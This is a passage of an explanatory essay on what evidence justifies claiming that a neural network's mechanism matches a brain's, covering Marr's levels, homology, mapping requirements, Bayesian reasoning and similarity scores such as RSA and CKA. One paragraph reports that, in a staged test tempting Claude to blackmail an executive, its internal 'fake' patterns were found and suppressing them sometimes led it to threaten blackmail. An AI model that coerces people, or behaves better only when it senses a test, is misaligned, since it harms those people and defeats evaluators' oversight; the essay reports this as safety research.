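# Evidence for claiming that an AI mechanism matches a brain mechanism

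## What is compared when a network is likened to a brain

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many small arithmetic steps, whose settings come from training on examples. Researchers often report that something inside such a network works like something in a brain, and have done so for object recognition, the sense of location, language and the memory of past events. Such a report is a *match claim*, a claim that a mechanism in a network corresponds to a mechanism in a brain at a stated level of description. A *mechanism* is a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce a particular effect.

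In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its language model, Claude, has something like a "global workspace", a term from a neuroscience theory of conscious thought. In this theory, the brain consists of many specialist systems that work side by side, unconsciously. A piece of information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared channel, the workspace, which broadcasts it to the other systems. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a set of internal patterns in Claude, each tied to a word, that seem to do the same job. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the pattern for "France" with the pattern for "China". This single edit affected four different computations, and Claude gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency.

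The experiment is good evidence that several of Claude's computations draw on one shared pattern, but it involves no brain. Claiming a match also requires specifying which features of the brain's workspace Claude shares and which it can lack without the claim failing. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) do some of this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They do not claim that language models reproduce the full architecture that global workspace theory ascribes to the brain. Signals in the brain circulate through recurrent loops, whereas the broadcast in the model happens during one pass from input to output. Whether a workspace without loops still counts as a workspace depends on the level of description and on what can be measured in the brain and in the model.

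### Units, layers and activations

The building block of a network is the *unit*, which at any moment holds one number, its *activation*. A unit computes that number from the units that feed it: it multiplies each incoming activation by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. Andersen and Zipser (1988), in *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations for visual-motor integration*, used this one:

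$$o_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\sum_i w_{ji}\, o_i + \theta_j)}}$$

Here $o_j$ is the activation of unit $j$, the $o_i$ are the activations arriving from the layer before, the $w_{ji}$ are the weights, and $\theta_j$ is a constant that sets the unit's threshold. The activation stays near 0 when the sum is very negative, rises as the sum grows and levels off near 1. Andersen and Zipser chose this curve because real nerve cells also sum their inputs, have a threshold and saturate.

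Units are arranged in *layers*. The first layer holds the input, the last holds the output, and the layers between them are called "hidden". Training starts from random weights. The training program compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, usually by *back-propagation*, which works backwards from the output to find how much each weight contributed to the error. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations change with every new input. Researchers mostly compare the activations with brain recordings.

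The same terms apply to large language models, though these are more elaborate. A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Every layer reads the list and changes it. Gurnee and colleagues explain that the list encodes little more than the token's identity at the first layer, and that at the last layer one fixed multiplication turns it into a score for every possible next token. The "France" pattern is a direction, meaning a particular combination of values across the whole list, so no single unit stands for France. Such a pattern is a *representation* if it carries information about something and later processing can use that information.

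A researcher can read all of these numbers exactly, for any input, as often as she likes, and can overwrite any of them, while neuroscientists have nothing close to this access to a brain.

### What brain recordings pick up

A microelectrode, a thin wire inserted into the tissue, gives the most detailed view of a working brain. Logothetis (2008), in *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI*, lists the signals it picks up: the electrical pulses, or spikes, of single neurons right beside its tip, the combined spiking of a small population within 100 to 300 micrometres, and slower voltage changes from cells within 0.5 to 3 millimetres. A spike lasts about a millisecond, and the electrode can time each one. However, such an experiment typically samples at most a few hundred neurons, usually in an animal.

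Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole human brain without surgery, but it measures blood oxygen, which changes after neurons have been active. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels. *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*, a review, gives their usual size as several millimetres and reports that the blood response peaks 4 to 5 seconds after the stimulus. One voxel can represent about a million brain cells, according to Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?*. Logothetis also describes experiments in monkeys' visual cortex in which the blood response stayed just as strong where spiking had stopped completely; the signal followed the area's input and local processing more than its output. So a network layer that predicts fMRI data well has predicted a slow average over a large population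 of cells, and quite different mechanisms could produce the same average.

Intracranial electrodes fall between the two. Surgeons implant them in people with drug-resistant epilepsy to find where seizures start, and some of these patients agree to do experiments while the electrodes are in. Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, put the reach of a standard contact at 3 to 5 millimetres of cortex and that of a microelectrode at 50 to 200 micrometres. The recordings track activity millisecond by millisecond. But they come from brains with epilepsy, and clinical need decides where the electrodes go. Placement therefore differs from patient to patient and tends to leave the occipital and parietal regions, at the back of the brain, thinly sampled.

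The instrument used to record brain activity limits what kind of match researchers can claim. fMRI can support a claim about which brain region responds to what, but a claim about the order of steps within half a second of thought requires electrodes.

### Marr's three levels

Even with measurements from both the network and the brain, researchers still have to specify what the two are supposed to have in common. They usually use a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) distinguished three levels at which one can explain a device that processes information. The computational level concerns the problem the device solves, the algorithmic level concerns the procedure it uses, and the implementation level concerns the physical material that carries out the procedure.

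The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* summarises Marr's example of a cash register. At the computational level, the register does addition, which the theory of addition describes; for example, adding zero changes nothing, and the order of the numbers makes no difference. At the algorithmic level, it adds the rightmost digits first and carries when a sum exceeds 9. At the implementation level, it is wires and transistors.

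A second machine might add 38 and 27 by starting at 38 and counting up 27 times. Both machines give 65, so they match at the computational level, but they differ at the algorithmic level. Nobody could tell them apart by their answers alone, but timing would help. The counting machine slows down as the second number grows, whereas the electronic register, which works from right to left and carries, slows down only when there are more digits. A mechanical register with gears could use the electronic register's algorithm while sharing almost none of its hardware.

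A claim that a network matches a brain is therefore almost untestable unless it specifies the level of comparison, because a critic can always find a level at which the two differ and a supporter can always find one at which they agree. For example, Anthropic concedes that Claude lacks the brain's recurrent loops. This weakens its workspace claim only slightly if the loops are just hardware, but considerably more if they are part of the procedure.

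### Two studies that set the pattern

The practice of comparing trained networks with neurons owes much to an accidental discovery. In January 1987 David Zipser, a researcher at the University of California, San Diego, was training a network to add two vectors as part of a study of back-propagation. The brain must solve a version of this problem to locate an object relative to the head, combining where the image falls on the retina with where the eyes are pointing. Zipser had given the network a hidden layer, though the task hardly needed one, and the hidden units turned out to resemble neurons that Richard Andersen had recorded in monkeys.

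Those neurons came from area 7a, in the parietal cortex towards the back of the brain. People with damage there can see objects but cannot reach for them accurately. Andersen's group kept each monkey's head still, had it look at nine different points in turn, and flashed a light at the same place on the retina each time. Many neurons kept the same preferred place on the retina but responded more or less strongly depending on the direction of gaze. Andersen and Zipser modelled the firing rate as a product, $A = G(e_x, e_y) \times W(r_x, r_y)$, where $W$ depends on the position of the light on the retina and $G$, the gain, on the position of the eyes. In over half the neurons affected by gaze, the gain was planar or largely so, which means that it rose steadily as the gaze moved in one direction. Only the population as a whole, and no single neuron, signalled the location of the light relative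 to the head at every eye position.

The network had 100 input units for the retina and four for eye position, and its output was the location relative to the head. Within about 1,000 training trials, its error fell below the 8-degree spacing of its retinal units. Its hidden units then kept their preferred place on the retina, like the neurons, while eye position scaled their responses. Zipser (1989) reports in *The Back Propagation Technique For Modeling Cortical Computation* that, for total activity, all the hidden units had planar gain, compared with 80% of the neurons.

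For the part of the response evoked by the light itself, the result depended on how the modellers encoded the output. With one format, 78% of hidden units had planar or steadily changing gain, and with another, 36% did, compared with 55% of the neurons. Andersen and Zipser took the difference between formats as a hint that the parietal cortex may use both. A less generous reading is that the modellers could change the network's percentage by choosing a different format, and the brain's happened to fall within the range they could produce. The network also failed to produce the peaked gain that they found in 22% of the cells, and the most complicated receptive fields in the monkeys looked more like those of the network *before* training. Zipser estimated that the hidden units could account for about half of the neurons.

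The resemblance also did not show how the brain learns. Zipser said that the results do not imply that the brain uses back-propagation. Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan later supported this in *A more biologically plausible learning rule for neural networks*. They trained a network on the same task by reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal drives the changes, and it too behaved like the neurons in area 7a. This suggests that the task itself pushes a network towards this kind of solution, whatever the training method.

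The second study made the idea quantitative. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from two macaques viewing 5,760 images of objects, such as cars and faces, in varied positions against unrelated backgrounds. The electrodes covered 168 sites in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects, and 128 sites in V4, which supplies most of IT's cortical input. The team then ran thousands of candidate networks on the same images. The better a network sorted the objects into categories, the better its activations predicted the IT recordings. Among networks optimised for sorting, the correlation between sorting performance and IT prediction was 0.78, though the optimisation used no brain data.

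They then built a stronger network, which recognised objects about as well as people did. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance (the variation left after allowing for noise between repeated trials) at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below the top matched V4 best, at 51.7%, so the order of the layers followed the order of the brain areas. As a control, the team tested a hypothetical observer that knew the correct category of every image. It predicted IT significantly less well than the network did, so the network's fit did not come merely from sorting objects into the same categories as the brain.

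In 1988, Andersen and Zipser compared individual hidden units with individual neurons, largely by looking at them, to see whether they had the same peculiar tuning. In 2014, Yamins and colleagues instead used regression to build a weighted mixture of network units for each recording site, and scored how well the mixture predicted that site's response to new images. This tests prediction more rigorously, but it gives up the idea that any one unit corresponds to any one neuron. xcorr's *How can a neural network be like the brain?*, an explainer on a neuroscience blog, remarks that such methods turn a hard philosophical question into "big number good, small number bad". Kay and Weiner had made a related complaint in 2017, in *Principles for models of neural information processing*, that deep networks were promising models of the brain but it remained unclear what type of explanation they provided.

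### Why the claims now concern language models

Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside trained networks. These networks reason and answer questions about themselves, but nobody designed their inner workings, and neuroscience has theories about how a system of many parts might do such things. Gurnee and colleagues also had a computational reason to look for a workspace. A common format lets a model write down an intermediate result once and use it in many places, which would help with any task that takes several steps.

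The result matters for several different reasons, one of which is safety. Anthropic used its technique on a staged scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an executive, and found "fake" and "fictional" among Claude's internal patterns before it had written a word. When the researchers suppressed such patterns, the model did sometimes threaten blackmail. That finding matters to anyone who tests AI systems, and it would hold even if the brain had no workspace.

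Anthropic says that its experiments do not show that Claude has experiences, and limits its claim to *access consciousness*, the availability of information for report, reasoning and action. Even so, Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) pointed out that the research paper uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times. Anthropic also suggests lessons for neuroscience, for instance that the functions of conscious access may not strictly require recurrent loops. Such lessons depend on how closely Claude's mechanism matches the human one. If the resemblance is only superficial, Claude's lack of loops is weak evidence about whether people need them. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, have examined the comparison at Anthropic's invitation. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), they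 see several close similarities, discuss their limits and propose further tests.

Four kinds of evidence can support a claim that a network matches a brain. Similar activity means that the network's activations and the brain's recorded responses vary in the same way across the same stimuli, as in the macaque study. Similar behaviour means that the two systems succeed, fail and slow down on the same problems, and comparing behaviour in this way would expose the counting machine. A causal intervention changes an internal state and measures the effect, as in the swap of "China" for "France". Evidence of functional role shows what causes a state and what that state causes, which lets one ask whether a state in the network and a state in the brain have the same function.

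## Stating the claim and its rivals

A result can support a modest claim without supporting a bolder one. Suppose a layer of a language model predicts activity in a brain region that responds to sentences. A researcher might use this result to make any of five claims, ordered here roughly from easiest to hardest to establish.

### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

The weakest claim is that the network *predicts brain activity*, meaning that a regression on its activations estimates what the scanner or electrode will record. This implies only that the activations and the recordings vary together. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite a cautionary paper in which the activity of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. Even excellent prediction doesn't require a shared mechanism. Cao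 and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, give the example of deep networks that predict a protein's folded shape from its genetic sequence, though no one thinks the networks' layers correspond to parts of a cell. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a similar argument about Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Centaur's activations also predict brain activity, but any system that handles the same tasks will reflect the structure of those tasks, so the fit is no evidence about the brain's algorithm or hardware.

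A stronger claim is that the network *represents the same distinctions* as the brain. For example, both systems might treat two photographs of dogs as alike and a dog and a chair as different, in a form that later processing can use. This claim is about what the systems represent and leaves open how either one arrives at the distinction.

The claim that the network *runs the same algorithm* is about the steps between input and output. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) ask what it would take for a physical system such as a brain to implement an algorithm. Roughly, they answer that each variable in the algorithm must correspond to some state of the system, and changing that state must have the same effect as changing the variable in the algorithm. For instance, a cash register that adds by carrying must have a state that holds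 the carried 1. If someone sets that state to 0 halfway through 38 + 27, the register should give 55 instead of 65. A machine that adds by counting up has no such state. However, the result depends heavily on which correspondences one permits. With a loose enough definition of "state", a determined researcher could find a carry in the counting machine too. Geiger and colleagues warn that lax rules may allow too many claims about representation.

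A claim that a part *plays the same functional role* means that a component in one system has causes and effects similar to those of a component in the other. Anthropic's workspace claim is of this kind. Such a claim is more specific than a claim about algorithms, because it identifies which component performs the function in each system, but it also covers less of each system, because everything else may differ.

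The strongest claim is that the network *is built the same way* as the brain, down to the cells and their connections. Hardly anyone claims this of language models. Cao and Yamins remark that we do not expect the same drugs to work on a network and a brain. Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, says the field deliberately gave up this kind of resemblance. He cites a recollection that Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, persuaded his colleagues that biology was the wrong place to look for inspiration.

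Evidence for a claim usually supports the weaker claims too, but it may give very little support to the stronger ones. The reason is *multiple realisability*, the principle that very different mechanisms can turn the same inputs into the same outputs. Guest and Martin illustrate it with two clocks that look identical from the front, one driven by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Resnik's example is the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. One program works forwards, keeping the last two numbers and adding them. Another finds the tenth number by first computing the ninth and the eighth, each from scratch in the same way. Both return 55, but the first does 8 additions and the second does 54.

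Researchers sometimes use evidence for one claim to support another. The survey *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) cites a finding that language models' activations map linearly onto brain responses to speech, and takes this and some other parallels to indicate that machines and humans "share similar underlying mechanisms of knowledge". The linear map supports the first claim on the list, but the conclusion is at least the third.

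### Homology and analogy

Biologists have long distinguished two kinds of resemblance. As Fitch (2000) defines the terms, two features are *homologous* if they descend from a common ancestral feature, usually with some divergence, and *analogous* if they are similar but descend from unrelated ones. The human arm and the bat's wing are homologous as forelimbs, while the wings of bats and flies are analogous.

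Nobody can watch the descent, so biologists need signs of it. Zachos and Hossfeld, in *Adolf Remane (1898-1976) and his views on systematics*, describe three criteria that the German zoologist Adolf Remane set out in 1952:

- **Position.** The features occupy the same place in comparable structures. The thigh bones of humans and dogs are homologous because each is the first part of the hind limb.
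- **Special quality.** The features share many specific details, the more complicated the better. Remane's example was the notochord, a stiff rod along the back, together with the neural tube, in vertebrates and in tunicates (sea squirts and their relatives).
- **Intermediate forms.** A series of forms connects two features that differ in both place and structure. Two of the tiny bones in the mammalian ear are homologous with the jaw joint of other vertebrates, and both embryos and the sequence of species show the transition.

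A series of intermediate species is evidence of descent only if one already has some idea of the family tree, and Zachos and Hossfeld note that this idea has to come from features other than the one in question. Otherwise the argument is circular. Match claims can be circular in a similar way if a researcher chooses which layer to compare because it resembles a brain area, then counts the resemblance as a discovery.

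A network and a brain have no common ancestor, so in the evolutionary sense they can at most be analogous, not homologous. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) raises this possibility with the question "Are we facing analogy rather than homology?" In *Alignment between Brains and AI*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) accept the analogy. They compared 630 networks with fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs, scoring how similarly each network and the brain arranged the same stimuli. Networks that performed better on standard tests also scored as more brain-like, with a correlation of 0.89 for the 36 language models and 0.53 for the 594 vision models. Shen and colleagues call this a form of convergent evolution and liken it to the camera-like eyes that vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses and their relatives) evolved separately.

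The comparison with eyes also shows the limits of convergence. Vertebrate and octopus eyes both have a lens and a retina, which an eye needs to form and register a sharp image. But the nerve fibres run in front of the retina in vertebrates and behind it in octopuses, so the shared need for a sharp image did not determine the wiring. The evidence of Shen and colleagues is similarly limited. It bears on representations, but they conclude that training drives networks towards "brain-like computational strategies", which is a claim about algorithms.

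Homology matters because it gives scientists a reason to expect similarities they have not yet observed. Resnik makes a related point about laboratory animals. Cancer researchers prefer mice because mice share cancer-gene pathways with humans, and influenza researchers prefer ferrets because ferrets share our lung physiology. In each case, the researchers knew about the shared mechanism first.

### Is training a kind of descent?

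One reply is that language models do descend from people in a way, because they learn from text that people wrote. A model that learns to predict what human minds produce perhaps inherits something of how those minds work.

Text contains the distinctions that people draw and many of their habits and mistakes, and a model can learn all of these. But biological parents pass on a copy of the instructions for building the mechanism, whereas text is only the mechanism's output. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, an online essay, offers a useful thought experiment in which aliens train a language model of the usual design on their own civilisation's internet. Would that model work like the aliens, or like our language models? Anyone who finds the second answer more plausible thinks that a model's design and training shape its mechanism more than the people who wrote its text do. Nobody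 has run the experiment, so it only tests intuitions.

Remane's criteria also suggest that descent through text is a weak kind of homology. A model and a brain share no body plan in which two parts could have the same position, and no series of intermediate systems connects them. The remaining criterion is special quality. A shared detail that the task does not require would be impressive in most networks, but a language model may have copied it from human writing. Two models fine-tuned from the same base model are a much better case of homology, because they started from identical weights and one can compare the same unit in the same layer of both.

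AI systems and brains share no common descent, so the argument for expecting their mechanisms to match has to rest on convergence. Resnik imagines two aliens who read nearly everything ever written, become superb conversationalists and let scientists probe their brains. He asks why anyone would expect to find mechanisms that correspond to ours. Sharks and dolphins face similar problems in catching prey, yet sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes. He also thinks convergence is less likely for language than for recognising objects, because language breaks down into very distinct subproblems. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that people process sound, grammar and meaning in a more unified way than this suggests, and that the parallel with vision holds. They add that dolphin scientists would learn a lot from sharks whose brains were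 easy to probe.

They probably would, which is a reason to study the sharks. But that reason would hold even if the two mechanisms had nothing in common, so it does not support the claim that they match. Futrell and Mahowald grant that the possibility of convergence does not show that it happens.

*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) presents reasons both to doubt and to expect that a network will arrive at the brain's solution to a task. Many network designs can approximate any function, so in principle a task has endless solutions, and there is no obvious reason to expect a trained network to use the brain's. Yet networks trained to track their own position from their movements have learned a type of circuit that biologists have also found in the fly's brain. Networks and brains do seem to converge sometimes, so each claimed match needs to be checked individually.

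### Mapping parts onto parts

What would such a check have to establish? Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, proposed a condition that philosophers call the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, or 3M. They wanted to separate models that explain a phenomenon from models that merely redescribe it. A model explains, on their account, if it meets two conditions:

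1. Its variables correspond to identifiable components, activities and organisational features of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon.
2. The dependencies among those variables correspond to causal relations among the components.

A model can become mechanistic without any change to its equations, once we learn what its variables correspond to in the cell. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley fitted equations to voltage changes in the squid's giant nerve fibre, and the equations described the nerve's firing well. Cao and Yamins recount a dispute over whether this was an explanation. Craver argued that it was incomplete because terms such as "activation" stood for nothing that anyone had identified, while another philosopher, Arnon Levy, defended such abstraction as normal in biology. All sides agreed that the model is mechanistic once its variables map onto subunits of the channels that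 let ions through the cell's membrane.

Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, objects to the stronger thesis that all explanations in neuroscience are mechanistic. She may be right, but her objection does little to help someone who claims that two mechanisms match, because that claim already implies a mapping between their parts. A researcher can reject 3M if they claim only that a network helps to explain the brain.

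Applied strictly, 3M seems to rule out every artificial network, since units lack spikes and much else that neurons have. Cao and Yamins therefore propose a revised version, 3M++, which adds two requirements. First, the model must be *runnable*, meaning that it produces the behaviour in question when given new examples of the input that the real system receives. The right description is the least detailed one that still runs and predicts the behaviour. A diagram with one box for each brain area omits too much, because it cannot recognise anything in a photograph. Second, the mapping from model to brain must be of the same kind that scientists need to map one animal's brain onto another's.

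These requirements exclude some impressive models. Researchers have trained a seven-layer network to accurately reproduce how a single cortical neuron responds to its inputs, but it doesn't qualify because its layers do not correspond to seven subsystems inside the cell. A huge network with one hidden layer could in theory imitate the whole visual pathway, but it would also fail because it would merge a series of brain areas into one. Cao and Yamins think the deep networks that predict activity along the monkey's visual pathway do qualify, although they say the remaining gaps in prediction are not trivial and expect that better models may need feedback loops.

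The evidence Cao and Yamins cite for this verdict is weaker than the standard requires. The second part of 3M concerns causes, but they rely on networks that predict recorded activity area by area and make errors like those of primates. Nobody in those studies changed a network unit and a neuron and compared the effects. Cao and Yamins also doubt that the brain has anything like Marr's algorithmic level, a layer of short, readable procedures between the hardware and the behaviour. If they are right, "runs the same algorithm" is often the wrong claim to make about a brain, and a better claim would be that the two share a mechanism at a stated level of abstraction.

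### Does the reasoning commit a fallacy?

Guest and Martin think that much of the field argues invalidly. In their reconstruction, researchers assume that if a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, it does what humans do. They then find that a particular model correlates and conclude that it does what humans do. This form is valid, but Guest and Martin argue that nobody really believes the first premise. If it were true, a model that plainly does not do what humans do could not correlate with human data. Yet image networks do correlate, and an imperceptible change to a photograph can make them label a panda as a gibbon. Researchers who see this still accept the correlation and try to improve the network.

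People can defend the converse premise, that if a model does what humans do, it will correlate with human data. But this premise and an observed correlation don't together imply that the model works as humans do. Concluding that it does is *affirming the consequent*, like reasoning that it must have rained because the street is wet, when someone may have washed it. Guest and Martin also describe the error as a false analogy. Clockwork and digital clocks both tell the time, but it doesn't follow that digital clocks need winding because clockwork ones do.

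This is correct as a point about deduction, but hardly any scientific evidence entails the theory it supports. Neuroscientists had this argument earlier over *reverse inference*, which is concluding, for example, that a person felt some emotion because a brain region linked with emotion was active. Poldrack (2008) accepts that reverse inference affirms the consequent. He replies that neuroscientists are trying to build explanations, not deductive laws, so an invalid inference can still be informative, and that Bayes' theorem can measure how informative it is. For example, a wet street makes it more likely that it rained, by an amount that depends on how often people wash the street.

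Guest and Martin anticipate part of this, noting that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as the fallacy and arguing that it works only when there are good explanations to choose from. They add that probabilistic reasoning is subject to the same constraints. So appealing to probability justifies the inference only if researchers state the rival explanations and how well each would account for the evidence.

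### The reply in numbers

Let $M$ be the claim that the two mechanisms are the same at the stated level, $R$ the rival explanations taken together, and $E$ a piece of evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of the claim once the evidence is in:

$$P(M \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(E \mid M)\,P(M) + P(E \mid R)\,P(R)}$$

Suppose that the claim starts with a probability of 10%, and that a high similarity score has a probability of 0.9 if the mechanisms are the same and 0.7 if they are not. These are made-up figures, but the second is not a wild guess. According to *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026), models with drastically different architectures and training all match neural data about equally well. They can hardly all share the brain's algorithm, so a high score must be common among networks that lack it. The calculation is then

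$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.09}{0.72} = 12.5\%$$

The score has moved the claim from 10% to 12.5%. Now suppose that the researcher instead intervenes in the network and gets a result with a probability of 0.8 if the mechanisms are the same and only 0.1 if they are not:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.08}{0.17} \approx 47\%$$

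The intervention supports the claim far more strongly than the score does, even though its result was slightly less probable under the claim. The strength of evidence depends on the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence under the claim divided by its probability under the rivals. This ratio is about 1.3 for the score and 8 for the intervention, so it would take nine independent similarity scores of this quality to outweigh the one intervention. The 60 million alignment measurements that Shen and colleagues report are far from independent, because they come from the same few brains and the same type of score.

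The starting probability also matters, and people who disagree about convergence will choose different ones. Someone with Resnik's doubts might start at 1%, while someone who thinks convergence is likely might start at 50%.

| Starting probability | After the score | After the intervention | After both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 7.5% | 9.4% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 47% | 53% |
| 50% | 56% | 89% | 91% |

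The similarity score carries little weight in any row. A claim that asserts more should also start with a lower probability, so evidence that makes it reasonable to believe in shared representations may still leave a shared algorithm improbable.

The same arithmetic applies to failures, which Guest and Martin accuse the field of explaining away. If a high score has a probability of 0.9 under the claim and 0.7 under its rivals, a low score has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, and should lower the probability of the claim from 10% to about 3.6%. A researcher who would have counted a high score as evidence for the claim has to count a low score as evidence against it, and in this example the low score is the stronger evidence.

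The hardest number to estimate is the probability of the evidence under the rival explanations, because it depends on which rivals one has thought of. When Anthropic's researchers replaced "France" with "China" inside Claude, four answers changed together. A global workspace predicts that result, but so does a simpler explanation in which several computations read one shared record of which country is under discussion, and Claude has nothing else that the neuroscientific theory requires. The likelihood ratio between these two explanations, based on the swap alone, is close to 1.

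## Comparing patterns of activity

How often systems with different mechanisms get the same high similarity score depends on which differences the score ignores.

Researchers mostly use three scores, all computed from the same kind of data. They present the same stimuli to the network and the brain and store the responses in two tables, with one row per stimulus. The columns are units in the network's table, $X$, and neurons, electrodes or voxels in the brain's table, $Y$. The two tables rarely have the same number of columns, and nobody knows in advance which unit, if any, corresponds to which neuron.

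### Representational similarity analysis

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) avoids this problem by comparing pairs of stimuli. For each pair, the researcher calculates how much the two rows of $X$ differ, for example by their straight-line (Euclidean) distance, and does the same for $Y$. This gives each system a dissimilarity matrix, with one number for every pair of stimuli, and the score is the correlation between the two matrices. Spearman's correlation, which compares only the rank order of the numbers, is commonly used in neuroimaging studies, according to *The topology of representational geometry*.

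Suppose stimuli 1 and 2 are photographs of animals on green backgrounds, and stimuli 3 and 4 are photographs of vehicles on grey backgrounds. In the table below, rank 1 marks the pair that a system treats as most alike.

| Pair | Brain | Network | Background reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (both animals) | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
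| 2 and 4 | 6 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 3 and 4 (both vehicles) | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

The network disagrees with the brain by one rank on two pairs. With $d$ for the difference in ranks and $n = 6$ pairs, its score is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{6 \times 35} = 0.94$$

The background reader registers only the colour behind the object. It responds identically to the two green photographs and identically to the two grey ones, so those pairs tie for first place and the other four tie for last. Its score is 0.83. (The short formula does not allow for ties, so this figure is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks.)

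A system that told animals from vehicles perfectly and ignored the background would produce the same ranks as the background reader, so it would also score 0.83. Separating the two systems requires new photographs, because no statistic can do it with these four. If animal 2 were shown on grey and vehicle 4 on green, and the brain's ranks stayed the same, the category system would still score 0.83, while the background reader would fall to −0.21.

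### Encoding models

An *encoding model* is a regression that predicts the brain's table from the network's. On one part of the stimuli, the researcher finds the weights $W$ that minimise

$$\|Y - XW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2$$

The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalises large weights, since a regression with thousands of units could otherwise fit noise. The researcher then predicts responses to the remaining stimuli and reports the predictions' correlation with the recordings or the share of variance they explain. For the macaque recordings, as xcorr explains, Yamins and colleagues guarded against fitting noise by letting the regression use only a limited number of combinations of units, instead of penalising large weights.

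This score usually measures only how well the network predicts the brain, so it doesn't penalize the network for features the brain lacks. xcorr points out that a large language model represents many things that most people do not, such as markup languages. The regression can give those features a weight of zero. The score is also vulnerable to the background problem, since a single unit that detects green would predict any voxel that responds more to those two animals than to those two vehicles.

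### Centred kernel alignment

The third score, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), fits no weights. After subtracting each column's mean, the researcher calculates, in the form that *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) gives,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^{T}Y\|_F^2}{\|X^{T}X\|_F\,\|Y^{T}Y\|_F}$$

Here each entry of $X^TY$ measures how much one unit and one neuron vary together, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA lies between 0 and 1. It can also be written as a comparison of two stimulus-by-stimulus similarity matrices, so it is closely related to RSA.

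Each stimulus can be represented as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Rotating all the points together mixes the units but leaves the distances between points unchanged. An example network has two units and is shown four stimuli. Unit A is +1 for animals and −1 for vehicles, and unit B is +1 for objects facing left and −1 for objects facing right. The stimuli include one of each combination. Comparing this network with altered copies of itself gives the following scores, which show what each measure ignores.

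| Change to the copy | Encoding model (no penalty) | RSA (Euclidean, Spearman) | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate the axes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Triple both units | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Triple unit A only | 1 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Regression without a penalty is unaffected by any linear map that loses no information, because $W$ can undo it. CKA is unaffected by rotation and uniform scaling, but uneven stretching changes its result. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues that CKA should behave this way, based on both intuition and how networks train. RSA behaves the same way with Euclidean distance, but rotation can change its result with correlation distance, the usual alternative.

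Ordinary centered kernel alignment (CKA) overestimates similarity when there are few stimuli. For example, in two networks with thousands of random units, every stimulus ends up roughly equally far from every other, so the two similarity matrices look alike even though the networks have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes an unbiased version that removes this inflation, so a value near zero means no more agreement than chance.

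Regression, RSA and CKA scores agree only moderately about which models are most brain-like. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) cites a comparison of many models in which regression and RSA scores correlated at 0.73, regression and CKA at 0.67, and RSA and CKA at 0.64. Careful studies therefore report more than one score. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) uses regression as its main measure and repeats its analyses with RSA and CKA. However, the repeats keep the original assignment of network layers to brain areas to save computation, so they are not fully independent checks.

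### High scores from the wrong features

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, recreated the background problem in real networks. They first trained a standard image network on photographs in ten categories and measured how dissimilar its responses to the categories were. Then they gave each category its own pixel position, chosen so that the distances between positions mirrored those dissimilarities. They added a pixel at the category's position to each photograph and trained a second network on the modified photographs.

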